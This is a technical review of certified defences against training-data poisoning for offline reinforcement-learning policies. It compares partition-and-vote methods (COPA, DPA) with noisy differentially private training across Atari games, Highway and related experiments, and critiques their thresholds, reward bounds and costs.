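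| Environment | Partitions | PARL | TPARL | DPARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 30 | 9.6–9.9 | 9.8–10.2 | 10.1–10.3 |
| Freeway | 50 | 16.8 | 17.1–17.3 | 16.9–17.6 |
| Breakout | 30 | 1.1–1.4 | 1.3–1.4 | 0.9–1.2 |
| Breakout | 50 | 2.1–2.4 | 1.9–2.4 | 1.6–1.9 |
| Highway | 30 | 4.2–5.0 | 3.0–4.3 | 2.8–4.1 |
| Highway | 50 | 6.5–8.0 | 5.0–6.6 | 4.6–6.7 |

A PARL threshold of 16.8 corresponds to a lead of about 34 votes out of 50, such as 42 to 8. In Breakout, the average lead is only about five votes.

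An average doesn't show how many steps have low thresholds. Wu and colleagues plot the full distribution as a stability ratio, the share of steps whose threshold is at least a given size. The averages alone put some limits on that share. Since no threshold can exceed 25, an average of 16.8 in Freeway means that at least 48% of steps have a threshold of 10 or more. In Breakout, an average of 2.1 means that at most 21% of steps do. With 30 partitions, DPARL's lowest average in Breakout is 0.85, so at least 15% of steps have a threshold of 0, which means the certificate doesn't cover even one added trajectory at those steps.

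Going from 30 to 50 partitions raised the maximum possible threshold by two-thirds, from 15 to 25, and the average thresholds rose by about the same proportion. PARL's average stayed at roughly two-thirds of the maximum in Freeway and 30% in Highway. Although each subpolicy had 40% less data, the subpolicies agreed about as often as before. More partitions would therefore probably have raised the thresholds further, at least until the subpolicies had too little data to learn the task.

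Pooling votes over several steps made much less difference. In Freeway, it raised the average by at most 0.8. In Highway, PARL had the highest average with every algorithm and with both 30 and 50 partitions. Pooling works badly there because the right action changes often. Under PARL, the policy switched actions at 49% to 62% of steps, depending on the algorithm and the number of partitions. Under TPARL, it switched at only 18% to 31%, because the earlier votes kept it on its previous action.

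Wu and colleagues' averages only partly support their claim that QR-DQN and C51 consistently outperform DQN on action thresholds. C51 has the highest average in all six Highway comparisons, but QR-DQN falls below DQN in five of them. In Freeway with 30 partitions, DQN beats both under all three voting rules. Many of these differences are also smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The averages give a defender little basis for choosing an algorithm, except perhaps C51 for Highway.

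### Why the subpolicies disagree more in Breakout

Wu and colleagues attribute the ranking of the environments to bottleneck states, where the subpolicies disagree although the best action hasn't changed. Such states may lie close to the boundary between two choices, either because the situation is hard to judge or because someone has poisoned the data. Freeway has few of these states, whereas in Breakout the agent has to account for the paddle's position and speed to return the ball at a good angle, and has to change direction often.

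Frequent changes of action can't be the whole explanation. The Highway policy changes its action at more than half of all steps under PARL, but its thresholds are about three times those in Breakout. When the subpolicies all switch together, the vote margin stays large.

Some of the disagreement in Breakout may also be harmless. While the ball is travelling away from the paddle, the paddle's direction hardly matters, so subpolicies trained on different recordings could easily choose different directions. Those steps would lower the average threshold, even though an attacker would gain little by changing the action there. The average gives them the same weight as the steps when the ball reaches the paddle and a wrong move can lose it.

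Poor training is another possible cause. Wu and colleagues report that the reward of the Breakout policies fluctuated substantially during their 50 epochs of training. Liu and colleagues later ran PARL with 50 partitions on a Breakout dataset of 3,648 trajectories instead of 209,049, and obtained average thresholds of 6.6 with DQN and 6.3 with C51, about three times the earlier figures. Their aggregated policies also scored over 300 points on clean data, against about 60 in the original experiments. The two tests may differ in the quality of the recordings, the training and the length of the episodes, so they don't isolate a cause. But the results make it hard to accept Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the thresholds measure each environment's intrinsic robustness. Better subpolicies probably agree more often in any game.

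### How much reward the bounds guarantee

The reward search covers 400 steps of Freeway (about 27 seconds) and 75 steps of Breakout (five seconds). With PARL and 50 DQN subpolicies, the unpoisoned policy earns 4 points over those steps in Freeway, 2 over those in Breakout and 28.31 in Highway. These rewards are the bounds at poisoning size 0.

Wu and colleagues plot the bounds for larger attacks. Liu and colleagues describe one point on the Freeway plot, where COPA certifies a loss of less than half the reward when an attacker poisons 0.008% of the trajectories (about ten of 121,892). They also say that 5 is the most reward COPA can certify in Freeway, presumably with a different algorithm or voting rule. A loss of less than half leaves at least three crossings, whether the unpoisoned policy makes four or five.

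For Breakout, the corresponding share is 0.0075%, or about 16 of the 209,049 trajectories. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' observation that Freeway tolerates a larger poisoning size than Breakout. The two could be compatible if they meant the size at which the bound reaches zero rather than falls by half. The Breakout bound starts at 2 and can only be 2, 1 or 0, so a fall "by half" means the loss of a single point. A score of two points also means that the ball has probably come back to the paddle only two or three times, so the bound covers very few of the bottleneck states that are supposed to make the game vulnerable.

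Wu and colleagues say they used short episodes because they wanted to compare algorithms and voting rules. They found a similar ranking of policies at several episode lengths. QR-DQN and C51 almost always had higher reward bounds than DQN, and 50 partitions gave higher bounds than 30. Pooling votes raised the bounds in Freeway but not in the other two environments. In Highway, C51 kept the highest bounds under large attacks because more of its states had high thresholds.

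A short search is reasonable for these comparisons. But only the Highway bounds give someone who wants to deploy the policy a guarantee that covers a whole episode of the task. The Atari bounds also apply to a deterministic version of the game. If the recordings do come from the logs of Agarwal and colleagues, the recorded game had a 25% chance at each step of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating its previous one.

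### Seventeen trajectories, or 0.014% of the data

Wu and colleagues report maximum thresholds of 0.02% of the dataset for Freeway and 0.01% for Breakout. Both figures match the ceiling of 25 trajectories, which is 0.021% of the Freeway data and 0.012% of the Breakout data. They therefore reflect the choice of 50 partitions and the size of the dataset, and provide almost no information about the policies. PARL's thresholds average 0.014% in Freeway and about 0.001% in Breakout. Wu and colleagues give no dataset size for Highway.

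The COPA paper compares its shares with the 20 traffic-sign photographs that Levine and Feizi certified with DPA, which are 0.05% of that dataset. This comparison favors COPA, because DPA reached 20 for half of the test images, while COPA's shares are for its single best state. Freeway's average of 0.014% would be a fairer comparison with DPA's 0.05%.

For an attacker who has to forge recordings and slip them into the dataset one at a time, the count matters, because 17 forged games take the same work whether the dataset holds a thousand games or a million. The share matters if the attacker controls a source of data. If 1,000 people had contributed equally to the Freeway dataset, each would have supplied about 122 games, and a single dishonest contributor would exceed every threshold that 50 partitions allow. A dataset from five training runs is more exposed, because whoever tampered with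 one run would control about 24,000 games.

A share can also look better because the dataset is small. Liu and colleagues computed PARL thresholds for Freeway from only 976 trajectories, and the average with DQN was 10.1. That is 40% lower than in the original experiment, but as a share of the dataset it is about 75 times as large, at 1%. Replacing a trajectory counts as one change in their work and two in COPA, but a factor of two would make little difference to this comparison.

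The smaller experiment also suggests that, in Freeway at least, computing cost may limit COPA's certificates more than the difficulty of the game does. Wu and colleagues think the low shares may reflect the intrinsic difficulty of certifying anything against poisoning. Liu and colleagues' subpolicies learned from only about 20 games each but still agreed well enough for an average threshold of 10.1. With 121,892 equally useful games, a defender could train about 6,200 such subpolicies, and if they agreed as often, the average threshold would be over 1,200. The true figure could be much lower, because the original recordings may be less useful, particularly those from early in training. Training 6,200 networks would also be expensive.

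### Other states, tasks and models

Each threshold is proven for its own state, but the averages depend on which states appeared in the 20 episodes. In the Atari games, those states all came from the first 1,000 steps. That probably matters little in Freeway, where traffic is similar at the start and end of a game. In Breakout, the wall loses bricks as the game goes on, so later states can look quite different from early ones.

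The averages also leave out states that the agent would reach only after an attack had changed an action. The reward search explores those states, but in the Atari games it stops after either 27 or 5 seconds.

Three simulators are a narrow basis for predicting thresholds on other tasks. Freeway has three actions and Breakout four, and a defender can replay any of these environments as often as needed. Wu and colleagues released their code for the Atari games and Highway, so other researchers could check how the results change with new random seeds or better-trained subpolicies. A new task would require training new subpolicies and counting their votes.

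*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies partitioning and voting to OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Its ensemble of 20 models votes on each token, or piece of text, in turn. This shows that the method can run on networks of that size, though it requires training 20 of them. But 20 voters can certify at most 10 changes, and a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, while the Freeway agent chooses among three actions. The paper calls its certificates rigorous but inherently conservative. Its results concern generated text, so they don't show how often 20 large policies would agree while driving a car or controlling a robot.

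## Tests on clean data: the cost in reward and computing time

Even if nobody attacks, the aggregated policy COPA uses to provide certificates may earn less reward than an ordinary policy, and it requires many networks instead of one. To measure the loss of reward, Wu and colleagues compared their aggregated policies with a single DQN policy trained on all the data. They ran each policy for 20 episodes, of at most 1,000 steps in the Atari games and 30 in Highway. The table gives the average reward and its standard deviation. Every row but the first uses 50 DQN subpolicies.

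| Policy | Freeway | Breakout | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, all the data | 12.00 ± 0.89 | 97.60 ± 117.28 | 28.90 ± 0.87 |
| PARL | 10.95 ± 0.97 | 60.25 ± 31.99 | 29.05 ± 0.62 |
| TPARL, window of two | 11.60 ± 1.02 | 37.90 ± 11.55 | 16.63 ± 9.93 |
| TPARL, window of three | 12.40 ± 0.58 | 25.90 ± 9.55 | 15.85 ± 8.52 |
| TPARL, window of four | 11.65 ± 0.65 | 14.95 ± 7.24 | 13.43 ± 8.29 |
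| DPARL, maximum of five | 11.90 ± 0.89 | 45.00 ± 13.44 | 22.51 ± 8.01 |

### Voting at the current state

In Highway, PARL's average is 0.15 higher than the single policy's, which is well within the variation between episodes. In Freeway, PARL loses about one crossing in 12. A 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 0.5 to 1.6 crossings, so random variation in traffic probably doesn't explain all of it.

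The Breakout result is much less certain. PARL scored 37 points less than the single policy on average, but the single policy's standard deviation is larger than its mean. Scores can't be negative, so a few very good games must have pulled the mean up. The mean and standard deviation imply that at least one of the 20 games scored more than 230. A rough 95% interval for the effect of PARL runs from a loss of 94 points to a gain of 19. A loss is more likely than a gain, but 20 games are too few to show how large it is or to rule out that there was none.

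Wu and colleagues say their Breakout policies are lower in quality but much more stable, because their scores vary less. Part of that reduction comes from the scores being lower. With a window of four, the standard deviation is 48% of the mean, hardly better than PARL's 53%. DPARL's 30% is a real improvement, though a defender would probably still prefer the single policy's occasional very high scores to a steady score of 45.

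The spread of rewards also matters in Highway, where PARL with 30 partitions averaged 28.07 with a standard deviation of 3.86. Nineteen episodes of about 29 points and one of about 11 would produce nearly the same figures, and the low score would most likely mean a crash. If so, a serious failure lowered the average by less than one point. Twenty episodes are far too few to compare how often two policies crash.

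Like the thresholds, these spreads don't include the variation from retraining the networks with new random seeds. That variation could easily matter in Breakout, where the reward was still fluctuating when training stopped.

### Voting over a window

Pooling votes over several steps helps in Freeway. A window of three steps raised the average from 10.95 to 12.40, more than offsetting the loss under PARL. The policies with a window beat PARL in 22 of 24 comparisons across the three learning algorithms and both numbers of partitions. With 50 partitions, the best window was three steps for DQN and C51 but four for QR-DQN, whose average of 12.80 was the highest in Freeway. Wu and colleagues report a single-policy baseline only for DQN, so the QR-DQN result is not evidence that voting beats ordinary training.

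In the other two environments, even a window of two cut PARL's reward by 37% in Breakout and 43% in Highway. A window of four cut it by 75% in Breakout and 54% in Highway. These losses are far larger than the uncertainty in the averages.

The likely cause is delay. Suppose all 50 subpolicies switch from action A to action B at the same step. Over a window of four steps, A still leads by 150 votes to 50. At the next step the two tie at 100, and B leads only at the step after that. TPARL therefore switches one or two steps late, depending on which action wins ties. If B is right for only one step, TPARL never takes it.

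The delay does little harm in Freeway, where the right action seldom changes, but in Breakout a paddle that turns two steps late can miss the ball. The table shows how often the policies changed action in Highway, alongside their rewards, for 50 DQN subpolicies.

| Voting rule | Steps at which the action changes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| PARL | 55.5% | 29.05 |
| DPARL, maximum of five | 40.1% | 22.51 |
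| TPARL, window of four | 26.1% | 13.43 |

PARL changes its action at 55.5% of steps, so it keeps each action for an average of only 1.8 steps. Many of its actions must therefore last a single step, and a four-step window tends to suppress these.

DPARL does better than TPARL because it can shrink its window to one step when the subpolicies agree on a new action. In Highway, its window averaged about 2.2 steps, but it earned more reward than TPARL with a fixed window of two under all three algorithms, with both 30 and 50 partitions. It still earned much less than PARL.

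The change rates support this explanation but don't prove it, because a policy may change its action more often than it needs to. Among the PARL policies with 30 or 50 partitions, the one that changed its action least often earned the most reward, so some of the changes were probably just switching back and forth between equally good actions. A direct test would be to delay the single policy's actions by a step or two and see whether its reward falls by a similar amount.

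For a defender, the choice of voting rule matters more than the decision to split the data. PARL reduced reward little or not at all in two environments and by an uncertain amount in the third. TPARL reduced reward by more than half in two of the three environments, without giving higher certified thresholds in those two.

### The cost of training 50 policies

Wu and colleagues gave every subpolicy the same amount of training as the single policy, so COPA with 50 partitions took about 50 times as much training. In the Atari games, 50 epochs of a million samples each came to 50 million samples for one policy and 2.5 billion for 50 subpolicies. In Highway, 3,000 epochs of 1,000 samples each came to 3 million and 150 million. The subpolicies don't depend on each other, so a defender with 50 machines could train them all in the time it takes to train one, but the total computation would still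 be about 50 times as large.

This schedule also makes the comparison of rewards more favorable to COPA than it appears. If the Freeway dataset holds about 250 million transitions and each sample is one transition, the single policy saw at most a fifth of the data. Each subpolicy had about 5 million transitions and sampled each of them ten times on average, so together the subpolicies learned from nearly all the data. Training the single policy with 2.5 billion samples would be a fairer way to measure how much reward a defender gives up for a given computing budget.

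The extra training might not have helped much in Freeway. Of the five subpolicies that Wu and colleagues plotted, most learned more slowly than the single policy but reached a similar reward, and a few failed to learn the game. A vote can still work when some subpolicies fail, but an attacker then needs to corrupt fewer subpolicies. In Highway, the plotted subpolicies learned as fast and as well as the single policy.

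In Breakout, neither kind of policy had settled after 50 epochs, and Wu and colleagues say they would need more computing to draw conclusions. The default in the instructions for *batch rl*, a copy of the code they built on, is 200 training iterations. If an iteration is the same as an epoch, their policies received a quarter of the default training. The gap between 60 and 98 points might then be due as much to when training stopped as to how the data were split.

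A defender could instead keep the total amount of training fixed. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* did this in its language-model experiments, training a single model for 5,000 steps and each of 20 models on partitioned data for 250. Under the same rule, each of COPA's Atari subpolicies would get one epoch, which is probably too little, since the policies trained for 50 epochs hadn't stabilized in Breakout.

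### The cost of running them

Wu and colleagues timed DPARL over episodes of up to 1,000 steps. With 50 subpolicies, a Freeway episode took 79 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the single policy, and a Breakout episode took 108 seconds, compared with 2.0. With 30 subpolicies, Freeway took 56 seconds and Breakout took 72.

At normal speed those 1,000 steps last 67 seconds, so DPARL with 50 subpolicies was too slow on the test hardware to play either game in real time, though it was nearly fast enough for Freeway.

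That figure may be too pessimistic for a deployed policy. Wu and colleagues explain the running time with the formula for computing DPARL's certificates, so the measured times may include computing a threshold at every step. A defender who only wants the action could skip that work, and PARL, for which they give no times, requires much less of it. They also say that the time grows with the square of the number of actions, which would make Breakout, with four actions, 78% slower than Freeway, with three. With 50 subpolicies, Breakout was 37% slower, which is closer to the 33% expected if time grew in proportion to the number of actions, but two games are too few to establish a rule.

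Most of the delay should disappear if the subpolicies run at the same time on separate processors. In the language-model experiments, an ensemble of 500 small models took 150 seconds to respond on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all 500 in parallel on separate processors would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds.

Sharing part of the network reduces computing time. In the same experiments, freezing the first 13 layers and training only the last three on each partition made the ensemble about six times as fast, but accuracy at choosing the right software tool fell from 67% to 54%. A defender of a game-playing policy could also try this, provided that the shared layers are never trained on data an attacker could have poisoned.

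Wang and Feizi reduced both requirements by making each network narrower. A layer's computation grows roughly with the square of its width, so they divided the width by the square root of the number of partitions. They tested this with DPA on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, after shrinking each photograph to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Partitions | Images per network | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
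|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281,167 | 52.5% | – | 5.3 hours | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 427,056 | 32.9% | 35.9% | 3.7 hours | 27 seconds |
| 4 | 320,292 | 24.0% | 32.1% | 3.3 hours | 30 seconds |
| 9 | 142,352 | 15.4% | 23.6% | 2.9 hours | 56 seconds |
| 16 | 80,073 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 2.9 hours | 78 seconds |

Training 16 networks took less time than training one, because each was narrower and trained on only its own sixteenth of the images. COPA's 50-fold increase in training time therefore comes from its schedule rather than from partitioning itself. Classification still took nearly six times as long with 16 networks as with one, though in theory it should have taken no longer. Some of the work, such as scoring 1,000 categories, doesn't shrink as fast as the rest of the network.

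### Plentiful and scarce data

Splitting the data reduced performance much more on ImageNet than it did for PARL in Freeway or Highway. Splitting the photographs into three parts lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points, and splitting them into 16 lowered it by 34. A network as narrow as those used with four partitions still reached 50.7% when Wang and Feizi trained it on all the images, so most of the loss came from having less data, not from using narrower networks.

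The reward or accuracy lost by splitting the data depends on how much each learner would still gain from more of it. A Freeway subpolicy trained on about 2,400 games seems to have learned nearly all it can, so the other 119,000 games would add little. An ImageNet classifier trained on 80,000 photographs has 80 from each category and would improve a great deal with more. Voting recovers some of the loss because the networks make different mistakes, but with 16 partitions it added only about seven points to the accuracy of a single network.

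The loss in accuracy depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the size of the dataset. Wang and Feizi also used a far easier test, counting how often the right category was among a classifier's 100 best guesses. It was among them for 97.0% of images with the single network and 83.2% with the 16 partitioned ones, a loss of 14 points instead of 34 from the same photographs.

One suggestion is to estimate the largest practical number of partitions by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples a learner needs to reach the accuracy the defender wants. The same ratio limits tolerable poisoning in the Lethal Dose Conjecture. A defender can estimate it with little computing time by training one subpolicy on a fiftieth of the recordings before training all 50. If that subpolicy plays nearly as well as a policy trained on everything, splitting the data should reduce reward only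 slightly. If it plays badly, combining the subpolicies by vote is unlikely to fix the problem.

Partitioning can sharply reduce accuracy when data are scarce. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied it to Cora-ML, a network of linked items that a classifier sorts into seven classes. With 80 partitions, each classifier had about 14 labelled examples, or two per class. The accuracy of the vote fell to about 40%, compared with 79% for one classifier trained on all the labels.

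Gosch and colleagues report competitive accuracy once they generate extra labels within each partition. The method first spreads the known labels to neighbouring items, then trains a classifier and adds its most confident predictions to the training set. The certificate still holds against an attacker who changes only labels, because every partition depends on its own labels and on links that the attacker can't alter. In COPA, the attacker can also forge the frames, so a defender using this idea would need some recordings from a trusted source.

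Trusted data can also help by giving every learner a head start. In the tool-choosing experiment, each of the 500 language models trained on only 100 examples, but together they could reach 67% accuracy because they all started from a model that already chose the right tool 40% of the time. The experiment doesn't include one model trained on all 50,000 examples, so we don't know how much splitting the data reduced accuracy.

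Another way to limit the loss of reward and the extra computing time is to use fewer partitions and prove that each can withstand more poisoning. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drop DPA's assumption that one altered example is enough to control a classifier. They calculate how many labels an attacker would have to flip to change each classifier's vote to each of the other classes, then find the fewest flips that would change the ensemble's prediction. On CIFAR-10, ten partitions withstood a median of 219 flipped labels, while 1,000 partitions withstood 173. With ten partitions, counting votes alone could never certify more than five flips.

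In several of their tests, a single model trained on all the data certified more images than any partitioned version, which would avoid the lost reward and extra computing time that come with splitting. However, the calculation covers only flipped labels, and its main results are for an idealised, infinitely wide network, which an ordinary network only approximates. No comparable calculation exists for the effect of a forged trajectory on a DQN subpolicy. COPA's guarantees therefore have to allow for one forgery completely controlling a subpolicy, so a defender who wants higher thresholds still has to train and run more subpolicies.

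## Comparison with certificates from noisy training

COPA limits an attacker by leaving each trajectory out of the training data for most of the subpolicies. The alternative is to train every policy on all the data, adding enough random noise that a few trajectories can't make much difference. Liu and colleagues took this approach and reported that it withstands the poisoning of 7% of the trajectories, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Most of that gap comes from the difference in size between the two datasets, and the rest depends on a privacy calculation that may be wrong.

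### Noise that hides a single trajectory

The method relies on differential privacy, which researchers developed to protect people whose records are in a dataset. Anyone who sees the result of a computation should be almost unable to tell whether the data included a particular record. Wang and colleagues note that the same property helps against poisoning, because an attacker has little influence over a model that barely changes in response to any one example.

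Training is random here, so each dataset produces a distribution of possible policies. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any datasets D and D′ that differ by one change and any set S of policies,

Pr[policy from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[policy from D′ is in S] + δ

For example, S might be the set of all policies that wait at a certain state. If ε is 0.1 and δ is one in a million, a single change can raise the probability that training produces such a policy by about 10.5% of its original value, plus one in a million.

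To protect individual transitions, the defender draws a random batch for each update of the network and computes how each transition would adjust the network's weights. The defender scales any adjustment larger than a fixed limit C down to C, then adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise level. To protect whole trajectories, the defender trains a copy of the network on each sampled trajectory, caps the copy's total change at C, and averages the changes before adding noise. The limit on a forged game's influence on an update is therefore the same whether the game has ten transitions or 2,000.

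The guarantee weakens as the attacker changes more of the data. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), which concerns models that many participants train together, gives a standard formula. For r changes, ε becomes rε, and δ grows by a factor of (e^(rε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). In the example above, ten changes give an ε of 1 and a δ of about 0.000016. A hundred changes give an ε of 10 and a δ of about 0.21, which makes the guarantee useless.

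### A lower limit on average reward

Suppose the total reward X always lies between 0 and b. Its average equals the area under the curve of Pr[X > t] as t runs from 0 to b. Playing the game doesn't use the training data again, so the privacy inequality also applies to the reward. At every t, the clean probability that X exceeds t is at most e^ε times the poisoned probability, plus δ. Adding this up over all t gives J(π) ≤ e^ε J(π′) + bδ, and rearranging gives the reward bound:

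J(π′) ≥ e^(−ε) × (J(π) − bδ)

Here ε and δ are the values for the whole attack. Suppose the clean policy averages 16.6 crossings in Freeway and no policy can exceed 40. With the same ε of 0.1 per trajectory, the bound is 15.0 after one changed trajectory, 10.1 after five, 6.1 after ten and 0.1 after 50. The calculation does not require searching through possible episodes, as COPA does, and that search limits COPA to short episodes.

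Liu and colleagues mostly use a variant called Rényi differential privacy, which measures the difference between the two distributions of policies using a kind of average of order α. It gives a tighter guarantee when training consists of many noisy updates. Its bound is e^(−ε) × (b^(−1/α) J(π))^(α/(α−1)). For ε = 0.5 and α = 10, the Freeway bound would be 9.1.

The defender also has to estimate J(π). Liu and colleagues train 50 policies, play ten games with each, and subtract a margin for sampling error. With 500 games and 99.9% confidence, the margin is up to 8.7% of b, or 3.5 crossings in the example. But the formula assumes 500 independent results, and the ten games played by each network all depend on how its training turned out. If the networks differ a lot, the effective sample size is closer to 50, and the margin could reach 11 crossings.

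J(π) is an average over the training noise as well as over the games, so a network that happens to train badly could still earn much less than the bound. COPA's bound applies to the one aggregated policy that the defender deploys.

### Votes among 50 noisy policies

To certify actions, Liu and colleagues let the 50 policies vote at each state. The votes estimate the probability that noisy training would produce a policy that chooses each action. Suppose the winning action has a probability of at least p₁ and every other action has at most p₂. The winner stays the same after an attack if

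e^(−ε) × (p₁ − δ) > e^ε × p₂ + δ

Fifty votes give only rough estimates of p₁ and p₂, so Liu and colleagues bound them with the method Jia and colleagues used for bagging, accepting a 0.1% chance of error. In Freeway, which has three actions, even a unanimous vote shows only that p₁ is at least 0.852 and p₂ at most 0.148. With an ε of 0.1 per trajectory, the threshold is 8. A vote of 40 to 10 gives bounds of 0.56 and 0.44, and a threshold of 1. If all the other votes go to one other action, an action needs at least 38 votes to get any certificate. Training ten times as many policies would raise the threshold for a unanimous vote from 8 to 20.

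In PARL, a vote of 40 to 10 gives a threshold of 14 or 15, but its policies are each trained on only a fiftieth of the data, so they tend to disagree more than policies from noisy training, which all learn from the same trajectories and differ only through the noise.

The 99.9% applies to each state separately, so a policy's many decisions cause the same problem as with bagging. Dividing the 0.1% among the roughly 2,000 decisions in a full game of Freeway would lower the unanimous threshold in the example from 8 to 5. Rezaei and colleagues call this kind of certificate stochastic and the other kind deterministic. COPA's certificates are deterministic, so the number of decisions makes no difference.

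Even with this certificate, a deployed system could choose a different action. The certificate guarantees only that the original action remains the most probable one, perhaps by 51% to 49%. If the defender trains 50 new policies on the poisoned data, the rival action could win their vote by chance almost half the time. The certificate is easier to interpret when read in reverse, like COPA's, because it then identifies the action that noisy training on the clean data would most often produce.

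### Environments with chance and continuous actions

Noisy training can certify rewards in many environments where COPA can't.

| | COPA | Noisy training |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, for action certificates | A finite list | A finite list |
| Actions, for reward bounds | A short finite list | Finite or continuous |
| Chance in the environment, for reward bounds | Not allowed | Allowed |
| What the defender needs for a reward bound | A simulator that can return to earlier states | Many complete episodes, and a known range for the total reward |
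| Confidence | Certain | 99.9% |

Liu and colleagues tested continuous actions on Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with 2,000 recorded trajectories. The average reward was 96.5 without noise and 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at noise levels of 1, 2 and 3. At noise level 2, they certified an average reward of at least 48.8 if an attacker poisons 200 trajectories and at least 23.2 if the attacker poisons 400. COPA can't produce a bound for this task.

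A real robot or vehicle could in principle run the 500 episodes without a simulator, but that would be slow, and perhaps dangerous if some of the 50 networks had trained badly.

### The 2025 rerun of COPA

Liu and colleagues used a dataset of 2 million transitions for each of Freeway and Breakout, and ran PARL with 50 partitions on the same data. The table gives the average reward on clean data and the mean threshold against poisoned trajectories.

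| Game | Training | Reward, DQN | Threshold, DQN | Reward, C51 | Threshold, C51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | – | 21.3 | – |
| Freeway | Noise 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 | 16.1 | 22.1 |
| Freeway | Noise 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 15.3 | 37.8 |
| Freeway | Noise 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 15.1 | 49.7 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 16.4 | 9.7 |
| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | – | 389.3 | – |
| Breakout | Noise 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 | 369.0 | 3.9 |
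| Breakout | Noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 270.4 | 9.3 |
| Breakout | Noise 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 102.7 | 21.7 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 330.1 | 6.3 |

In Freeway, even the lowest noise level reduces DQN's reward by 16%, but tripling the noise reduces it by less than one further crossing and triples the threshold. Breakout is much more sensitive to noise. The highest noise level reduces DQN's reward by 30% and C51's by 74%.

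Liu and colleagues compare the methods at the middle noise level, where they consider the rewards similar. With DQN, noisy training has nearly six times COPA's mean threshold in Freeway for about the same reward, while in Breakout the thresholds are close, at 7.6 and 6.6. The comparison isn't fair for C51 in Breakout, because the policies trained with noise earn 60 points less than COPA's. Interpolating between noise levels 1 and 1.5 to match COPA's reward gives a threshold of about 6.0, slightly below COPA's 6.3.

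The "5 times larger" certified radii in the abstract are maximum thresholds, taken from the single best state. With DQN, the maximum in Freeway is 66, against COPA's 13. In Breakout it is 99, against COPA's 25, the highest threshold possible with 50 partitions. The maximum is misleading for Breakout because the mean is 7.6, so at most 15% of steps can have a threshold of 50 or more.

COPA's results in Freeway look as if some subpolicies failed. With C51, the mean threshold is 9.7 and the maximum is 10, so the vote was probably close to 35 to 15 at nearly every step. A fixed group of about 15 subpolicies that never learned to move up would produce this pattern. Each subpolicy had only about 20 games to learn from, and Wu and colleagues saw a few fail even with 2,400 games. Better training could raise COPA's thresholds in Freeway without any new proof.

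### Seven per cent and 0.008%

In their abstract and conference slides, Liu and colleagues highlight the share of the data that an attacker can poison before the certified reward falls by half. They present these figures without the dataset sizes, which differ enormously.

| | Freeway | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| COPA, share of trajectories | 0.008% | 0.0075% |
| COPA, size of dataset | 121,892 | 209,049 |
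| COPA, number of trajectories | about 10 | about 16 |
| Noisy training, share of trajectories | 7.17% | 2.05% |
| Noisy training, size of dataset | 976 | 3,648 |
| Noisy training, number of trajectories | 70 | about 75 |
| Ratio of the shares | about 900 | about 270 |
| Ratio of the numbers | about 7 | about 5 |

The Freeway share of 7.17% evidently refers to the small dataset, since it equals 70 of 976 trajectories. COPA's shares come from the original experiments, because Liu and colleagues reran its action thresholds but apparently not its reward search. The same ten trajectories would be 1% of the small Freeway dataset, and COPA's ceiling of 25 would be 2.6%.

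Even the ratios of 7 and 5 compare different guarantees. COPA's bound covers only the short, deterministic openings of the two games, where there are few points to lose. The bound from noisy training covers the average reward over games of about 2,000 steps in Freeway and 600 in Breakout. The fall "by half" is also relative to a reward that the noise has already lowered. Liu and colleagues don't give the noise level behind the 7.17% and 2.05%. If the Breakout figure comes from DQN at the highest noise level, half of the reward is 134 points, or 35% of what DQN earns without noise.

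The two ways of counting replacements make the comparison even less clear. COPA's ten changes cover only five replaced games, whereas the 70 changes of Liu and colleagues should cover 70. By that count, noisy training tolerates 14 times as many replacements in Freeway. But common privacy analyses of noisy training compare datasets that differ by one addition or removal, so a replacement counts as two changes. If Liu and colleagues used such an analysis, their figure covers 35 replacements, and the advantage is again sevenfold.

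### Doubts about the trajectory thresholds

The comparison so far assumes that the thresholds from noisy training are correct. These thresholds depend heavily on how the defender adds up the privacy loss. With DQN in Freeway at the middle noise level, Rényi accounting gives a mean threshold of 58.7, while (ε, δ) accounting gives 0.7. An error in the accounting could therefore change the result completely.

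*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) identifies such an error in earlier work on classifiers by the same five researchers. An attacker who forges r examples can push an update up to r times as far as one forged example, and the earlier analysis omits this. The work on policies builds on that analysis and also relies on a guarantee for groups of changes. Liu and colleagues don't give the group formula they used, so the criticism doesn't settle whether the thresholds for policies are wrong.

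A rough calculation suggests that a vote of 50 policies trained with this noise can't certify an action against 59 forged trajectories. Liu and colleagues set the sampling rate to give batches of 32. If that means 32 of the 976 Freeway trajectories in each update, a batch contains on average about two of the 59 forged ones. Each can shift the update by up to C, and the middle noise level has a standard deviation of 2C, so two can shift it by about one standard deviation. Over 100 updates, these shifts can add up to 100 times as much, while the noise grows only tenfold because it partly cancels out. The total shift can then reach about ten standard deviations of the accumulated noise, but even a unanimous vote of 50 policies can certify an action against a shift of only about one standard deviation.

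On these assumptions, the threshold could be at most 6 after 100 updates and 2 after 1,000, both lower than COPA's 10.1. A threshold of 58.7 would be possible only if training used a single update. Liu and colleagues don't report the number of updates, but training a network to play Freeway takes more than one.

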